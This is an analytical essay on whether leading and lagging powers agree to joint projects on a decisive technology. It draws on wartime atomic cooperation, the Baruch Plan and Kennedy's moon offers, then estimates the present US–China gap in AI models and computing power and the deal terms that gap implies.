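- Scientists working on the same part of the problem would exchange research freely, but the two sides would make special arrangements for anything concerning the design and operation of large plants.

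These were largely American terms. Bush and Conant found nothing in the final draft that contradicted the restrictive policy they already had. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the clause on special arrangements to withhold whatever he wanted. Apart from one visit by the physicist James Chadwick, the British stayed outside Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium. In 1941 Roosevelt had raised the possibility of running the whole effort jointly. Two years later Britain got a minority of the seats on a committee and places in selected laboratories. The linear baseline predicts a move in this direction, where a deal is still available but the laggard's share is much smaller.

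Britain's veto over use of the bomb fits that prediction badly. Britain was doing perhaps a tenth of the work, yet it obtained an equal say in the project's most important decision. One reason may be that the United States seemed to give up little by granting the veto while both countries were fighting the same enemies, and Britain did consent in July 1945 to the bomb's use against Japan. Another may be that Roosevelt never had to defend the veto, because he kept the agreement secret from Congress, which was unlikely to support it.

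The United States signed partly because Britain still had something to offer. By March 1943 Bush and Conant had decided that Chadwick and one or two colleagues could help enough with bomb design to justify the risk to secrecy. Speed mattered because the American committee thought Germany might be six months to a year ahead. In the baseline, d is what two sides lose by failing to cooperate, and here that loss was delay in the race against Germany. If, for illustration, working apart put 5% of the prize at risk and the United States had a 95% chance of finishing before Britain, the zone of agreement would give the United States about 90% to 95% of the prize. That range is narrow and close to what Britain accepted.

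But a gain that small doesn't explain why Roosevelt overruled his own advisers. Wellerstein credits Churchill with persuading the president that full cooperation was the only course. Hopkins told Roosevelt in July that the president had made a firm commitment and would have to go through with it. The committee's December recommendation applied only if the subject were "considered by itself", but Roosevelt was also planning the invasion of Europe with the same ally and did not consider the bomb in isolation. A quarrel over it could have damaged everything else the two countries were doing together. Linking the bomb to other issues created room for a deal that might not have existed if they had bargained over the bomb alone.

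### What the promises were worth after the war

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt told nobody in his government. After his death, American officials had no authenticated copy, and the secretary of war had to ask London for one.

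The concession that had looked too generous in 1943 lasted less than five years. In August 1946 President Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act under which anyone who passed on restricted information could face execution. In June 1947 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, said London felt Washington had not kept its wartime promises. Douglas, the American ambassador, answered that the law bound his government. A new agreement in January 1948 replaced the Quebec terms, removed the British veto and gave the United States more of the Congo's uranium, half of which had been going to Britain.

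This looks like Powell's commitment problem, but it is less clear that a growing American lead caused it. British scientists had learned a lot at Los Alamos, so the gap in knowledge had if anything narrowed. The change of attitude came with the bombing and surrender of Japan, according to an official American summary published by the Office of the Historian. Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when it passed the Act, and news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had just strengthened the members who opposed any sharing.

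Working with the Americans had improved Britain's odds of building a bomb alone if the partnership ended, as the theory of joint projects suggests it would. Britain secretly started its own weapons programme in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952. The joint project had also leaked to the Soviet Union through Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos and the most important of the wartime atomic spies, so the Americans who had wanted to exclude the British on grounds of secrecy had a point. His exposure in February 1950 ended the small remaining chance of a new joint programme. The two countries did not reach a durable agreement until 1958.

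| Period | Gap | Common enemy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | Britain ahead in research | Germany, but only Britain is at war | Britain lets the offer lapse |
| Winter of 1942–43 | United States far ahead | Germany, both at war | United States cuts off most information |
| August 1943 | United States far ahead | Germany, both at war | Merger on mainly American terms |
| 1946 | Only the United States has the bomb | None as pressing | United States ends the exchange |
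| 1958 | United States ahead, but Britain has its own hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union, after Sputnik | Lasting agreement |

The size of the gap explains these results poorly. The second and third rows are the clearest evidence, because the outcome reversed in less than a year even though the American lead did not shrink. A common enemy explains the results somewhat better, though there was also one in the winter of 1942–43. Brown attributes the final success largely to the alarm Sputnik caused in Washington and to Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's skill in using it. Britain's progress towards a hydrogen bomb probably also helped, because the United States had less to protect from an ally that could already build one.

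### The Baruch Plan and a laggard with time on its side

The second case involves rivals. In 1946, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. The offer was based on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), a study for the State Department. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had sent to the United Nations, presented a revised version in June. An international agency would control every dangerous activity, including uranium mining and the production of bomb material. Once the agency was working, the United States would scrap its arsenal. Baruch added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

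Moscow proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons before settling how to check compliance. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan failed because it needed Soviet agreement.

Here the leader made the offer and the laggard turned it down, whereas under the window hypothesis a leader sure of its lead would refuse to share. The size of the gap at the time doesn't show why the Americans were willing to be generous. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders had declared that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic power. To Washington the bomb was an asset that would lose its value, as the Maud research had been to Anderson.

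American officials disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Groves thought it might need up to twenty years, while Bush and Conant had suggested three or four. Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, knew how much Fuchs and others had told his scientists, and the Americans did not. This private information made the laggard more confident than many officials in Washington would have thought reasonable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

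The order of the steps made this worse. To accept the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. Suppose a completed plan was worth 0.5 to the Soviet Union. If it expected to catch up and race on even terms, with d at 0.2, racing was worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the plan collapsed before the Americans disarmed, it would have had perhaps a one-in-ten chance of winning the race that followed, worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. On these invented numbers, it should have refused if it saw more than about a 24% chance of collapse. If it had expected only a 30% chance of winning a race, racing would have been worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and it could have tolerated about a 62% chance of collapse. A laggard that expects to catch up is therefore much harder to persuade to stop first.

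Enmity and fear of inspection explain the refusal at least as well. Inspections would have opened a secretive state to foreigners, and without a veto Moscow would have faced a United Nations in which the United States could usually count on a majority. Stalin may also have been unwilling to accept any arrangement that left him without his own bomb. Americans were divided over the offer too. Brown describes views ranging from preserving the advantage at all costs to relying on international control, and Truman signed the secrecy law while the talks were still under way.

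An earlier opportunity came before anyone had the bomb, when Bostrom's argument for agreeing behind a veil of ignorance would have been strongest. Roosevelt and Bush discussed postwar control of the bomb at some length on 9 October 1941, but OSTI records no follow-up, because the few officials who knew of the project were concentrating on making it work. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to be open about the bomb to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was sympathetic until Churchill talked him out of it. Uncertainty about the outcome did not lead to an agreement, because the governments that might have bargained were preoccupied with other matters, and the Soviet Union, a future rival, was not supposed to know about the project.

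### Two invitations to the moon

The Soviet Union led the United States in space. Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in April 1961, and in May Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a landing on the moon. He chose that goal partly because it would reduce the Soviet lead. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had advised that a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviet Union had. Both sides would have to build a new one, so the race was much more open than the headlines suggested.

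When the two leaders met in Vienna in June, Kennedy suggested that they go to the Moon together. Khrushchev wavered, then said that cooperation would have to wait for disarmament, because the same rockets were used for spaceflight and weapons. His reluctance may have come from pride in the Soviet lead, but he could also have been protecting private information. The Soviet Union was far ahead in spectacular launches but, as Washington discovered that year, had only a handful of long-range missiles, and a joint project might have exposed the shortage.

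In February 1962 John Glenn became the first American to orbit the earth, as Soviet cosmonauts already had. Khrushchev then wrote to Kennedy in favour of pooling their efforts, and by June negotiators had agreed on modest exchanges involving weather satellites, measurements of the earth's magnetic field and a communications experiment. Neither side had to share its rockets for these projects.

Kennedy repeated his larger offer, a joint moon landing, at the United Nations in September 1963. By then the American space programme had grown enormously, relations had improved since the Cuban missile crisis, and the two countries had just signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The Soviet Union did not accept. Congress was also hostile to the idea and barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. Kennedy was killed in November, and in August 1964 the Soviet leadership approved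 its own moon-landing programme.

Khrushchev's son Sergei said in the 1990s that his father had come to favour the second offer and would probably have accepted it had Kennedy lived. He also said that his father had refused the first offer partly because he feared revealing how few missiles the Soviet Union had. The claim about missiles fits the military facts. The claim about the second offer is a son's recollection of private conversations more than thirty years earlier, about a decision Khrushchev never took, so it is weak evidence that only the assassination prevented a deal in 1963. Even if Khrushchev had been willing, the Soviet military would have had to open its rocket programme and the American Congress would have had to change its mind.

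The United States and the Soviet Union eventually flew a joint mission in 1975, when an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked. By then the Americans had won the race to the moon, so the project could no longer affect who got there first.

### How far these cases can test the models

Nobody can estimate a threshold from this record, such as the longest lead at which a deal survives, because too much else changed along with the gap. In every case the negotiators cared about secrecy and domestic opinion as well as who was ahead. The sample is also biased, because it contains only gaps at which someone thought an offer worth making. It would miss cases where the leader was so far ahead that nobody bothered to ask.

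The cases still show that the size of the gap does not by itself decide whether rivals join. A small gap and an uncertain outcome were not enough in 1941, and a large gap did not prevent a merger in 1943. Access was an obstacle in both failures between enemies. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners see its uranium mines in one case, when it was behind, and its rockets in the other, when it was ahead, and it refused both times. Access was also limited in the 1943 merger, but the British accepted places in American laboratories without being able to inspect everything, because they trusted their ally enough and had no alternative they could afford. If the United States made China an offer on the same terms, China would have much less trust in it than the British had, and a programme of its own.

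## How large and how certain is the American lead over China now?

China's publicly available models are about two to ten months behind those of the United States, depending on the test and the method of counting. The American advantage in computing power is larger, at somewhere between seven and nine to one. Neither figure estimates either country's chance of winning, and the public comparisons leave out the strongest American models.

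### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in December 2025, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March, so it was eight months behind.

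Google's best model had scored 154 by then, about nine points above DeepSeek's. According to Epoch AI, the top American score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gap also equals about eight months of progress.

Most measurements from 2026 compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which run only on servers their developers control. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the comparison is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the two countries, although it leaves out China's closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

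*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until the laggard releases a better model.

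Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and finds a lag of 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model on hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is more than half a year behind. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The difference suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers train on similar questions.

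Even a single index can give two estimates of the lag. Epoch AI reports a four-month lag for 2026, alongside an average gap of eight points, but at 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take seven months. One reason for the mismatch may be that the frontier moves in jumps. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a laggard's score usually falls between those of two leading models. Counting from the later, better model makes the lag look too short, and counting from the earlier one makes it look too long. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth curves fitted to each side's scores.

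Percentages are even less useful, because they depend on the scale of the test. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% and described it as the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi's 337 is 8% below the leader's 368, even though China is only three months behind in that comparison.

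### Why is computing power a different kind of lead?

Computing power affects how fast each country will move next, which a lag in months between their past releases doesn't measure. The United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18% of the chips but much less of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and has to work around export controls. Epoch traces the chips mainly through customs records, which is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

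These shares give a ratio of about seven to one. Dan Wang uses the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and puts the American lead in models at six to nine months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one and argues that this, rather than a research lead of a few months, is the real American advantage. A country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Later it can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

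Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. With a nine-to-one American lead split equally among five companies, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project.

America's greater computing power should widen its lead. If the United States is four months ahead and progresses 20% faster, China would cover in the next two years what the United States covers in 20 months, so the lead would double to eight months. But Mozilla's figures suggest the opposite. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends may not continue, because a follower that relies on copying has less to copy as it gets closer, as in Gan's simulations.

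The chance of winning depends on the lead at the finish, and so on both sides' speed as well as today's gap.

### What could make the real lead larger or smaller?

The American lead may be much larger when unreleased models are counted. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. It also reported that some employees are debating whether future frontier models should ever be released.

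Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the real gap depends on which side is holding back more. If the private American models were six months ahead of the public ones, and the private Chinese models were two months ahead, a public gap of three months would mean a real gap of seven. If American companies stopped releasing their best models altogether, the public gap would shrink towards zero while the real one might be growing. Beijing would then have more reason to think China was catching up, while Washington would have less.

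AI is also speeding up AI research. The evaluator METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to help from AI. If only the leader speeds up, a lag in months understates how far behind the laggard is, because three months at twice the old pace produces as much progress as six months at the old pace. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record. At the usual 14 points a year, that gain would take more than four months. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the release is a single data point.

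The country that is behind can narrow the gap by copying. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than working out how to build the stronger one. American companies and officials are trying to stop this, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the crackdown and chip controls could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Keeping the best American models private would have a similar effect, because outsiders could not collect their answers to train on.

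Chips are the other bottleneck, and the evidence on how many China has is poor. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares the two countries' statistics for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If smuggling is on this scale, China may have been closer to the United States in computing power than official records imply, but it also has more to lose if enforcement improves.

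Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Suppose each new Moonshot model is two months behind the best American model at release. The lag would grow to eight months before the next release if releases were six months apart, and to 14 months if they were a year apart. Another Chinese company might release something better in the meantime, but it would probably face the same chip shortage.

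### When does a lead feed on itself?

All of this could push the lead either way, and a model from RAND, an American research organisation, sets out which way it goes. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, imagines a leader and a follower in a world where AI can replace human workers at any task. He tracks three main gaps between them:

| Gap | What widens it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
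| Quality of the technology | Better AI helps to invent better AI, and wide use provides lessons | Ideas spread to the follower |
| Deployment, or how much work AI does in the economy | Better technology is worth using more widely | Imitation, saturated markets, shortages of hardware |
| Hardware | Higher income pays for more chips and data centres | The follower invests, and supply chains spread |

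These and differences in other capital determine the gap in income, and income pays for hardware. A leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when the feedbacks alone are strong enough to keep widening the gaps until the follower can't realistically restore the balance. This is an advantage in wealth, so it doesn't necessarily bring the power to coerce anyone.

The simplest case has plentiful hardware and a head start that has worn off. Let x be the gap in technology and z the gap in deployment, both on a logarithmic scale. They change each year at the rates

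rate of change of x = λ<sub>x</sub>x + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ<sub>z</sub>z.

A negative λ means that a gap fades if left alone. At λ<sub>x</sub> = −0.14, for example, half of a technology gap disappears in about five years. β measures how much wide use improves the technology, and ρ how much better technology widens its use. Both gaps close if

λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> < 0 and λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> > βρ.

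A lead can become permanent in two ways. If AI speeds up AI research so much that λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, the technology gap grows by itself. A lead can also grow when both λs are negative, if the product of β and ρ is larger than the product of the λs. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If they are each 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though ideas constantly leak to the follower.

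A hardware shortage slows the leader's deployment, but it helps the follower only if the leader can't buy its way out. When the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, it overcomes the shortage, which the poorer follower can't afford to do.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The gaps eventually closed in about a fifth of them, while in about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because he drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five-eighths of the simulations assumed from the start that a technology lead helps the leader pull further ahead. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The main result is therefore that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether λ<sub>x</sub> is positive or negative, which nobody knows.

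The length of the initial lead mattered less. When capital adjusted quickly, the gaps closed in about a fifth of runs whether the head start was three months or 24. The longer head start did widen the gaps in the other runs, and the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46% to 62%. On this model, whether the United States is three months ahead or nine matters less than whether its lead is making the next advance easier.

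The evidence is mixed on whether the American lead is starting to reinforce itself. METR's estimate of faster research and the rising American share of computing power are consistent with that. The fairly steady lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is consistent with ideas still spreading, but it may only reflect what American companies have chosen to release.

The follower also becomes less able to respond over time. Sytsma tests what happens if, once the leader is five times richer, the follower starts denying it hardware and slowing its research. Medium-strength obstruction prevents a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the cases where λ<sub>x</sub> is negative, but in only 6% of those where it is positive. A follower that wants to use such threats to get better terms should therefore use them early.

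The model leaves out agreements, misaligned AI and war, so it can't be used to judge how dangerous a race would be. The gap in the model also grows slowly compared with the pace of the AI race. Even in the runs where technology speeds up its own development, the gap takes about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold.

### What do these estimates imply for the terms?

The table applies the earlier formula for p, the leader's chance of winning, to three leads and three values of σ, the standard deviation of the lead at the finish. The leads are Raschka's three months, Epoch AI's average of seven months and its maximum of 14. The values of σ are guesses, but one well below six months would be hard to defend, because Epoch AI's measured gap has varied by ten months in three years. As before, the linear zone assumes a race disaster risk of 0.2, and the log-utility zone assumes no disaster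 risk and a prize of 10,000 units.

| Lead | σ | Leader's chance, p | Leader's share, linear | Leader's minimum, log utility | Width, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 months | 0.55 | 44–64% | 2% | 98% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 0.60 | 48–68% | 2% | 97% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.69 | 55–75% | 6% | 94% |
| 7 months | 24 months | 0.61 | 49–69% | 3% | 97% |
| 7 months | 12 months | 0.72 | 58–78% | 8% | 92% |
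| 7 months | 6 months | 0.88 | 70–90% | 33% | 67% |
| 14 months | 24 months | 0.72 | 58–78% | 8% | 92% |
| 14 months | 12 months | 0.88 | 70–90% | 33% | 67% |
| 14 months | 6 months | 0.99 | 79–99% | 91% | 9% |

These are illustrations, not estimates of what either government would accept. In the middle row, a United States that valued each additional percentage point equally would want at least 58% of a joint project. It would accept an equal split in only three of the nine rows, but with log utility it would accept one in every row except the last.

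If d = 0.4(1 − p) and cooperation uses up 5% of the prize, as assumed earlier, no terms would suit both sides in the three rows where p is 0.88 or more.

The two governments may also accept different rows. Suppose Beijing accepts the top row and gives itself a 45% chance, while Washington accepts the middle row and gives itself 72%. With d at 0.2, the linear zone then covers only about 6% of the prize. If Washington counts its unreleased models and computing power and puts its chance at 88%, there is no zone. Both could defend their views with published figures, since a Chinese official can cite a gap of 3% and an American official can cite a ratio of nine to one.

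### What have the two governments offered each other?

The United States and China held a first round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the two countries agreed to restart official talks, and they held further meetings in September.

Agreeing to talk is a much smaller step than offering a joint project. Talks about risk don't change either side's programme, though they could lead both sides to demand less if they raised the shared estimate of d. A promise about nuclear command is easier to make than most, since it doesn't slow either side's progress or require them to agree on who is ahead.

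An agreement on pacing would go further by limiting how fast each side develops AI, but both would keep their own laboratories and whatever they produced. The pacing Parrack recommends doesn't even need China's consent. He thinks the United States can slow down because it would keep its advantage in computing power, which supports caution but not sharing. Only a joint project would require the two governments to settle who controls the result and who gets what.

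Chips are the most concrete thing Washington can offer at present. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of export controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either. A transactional deal would exchange chips for a concession on some other issue, with no shared control over AI. It would also strengthen China's outside option, because China would still have the chips if the two sides later raced. Strict enforcement would weaken that option but also give Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington wanted a partner.
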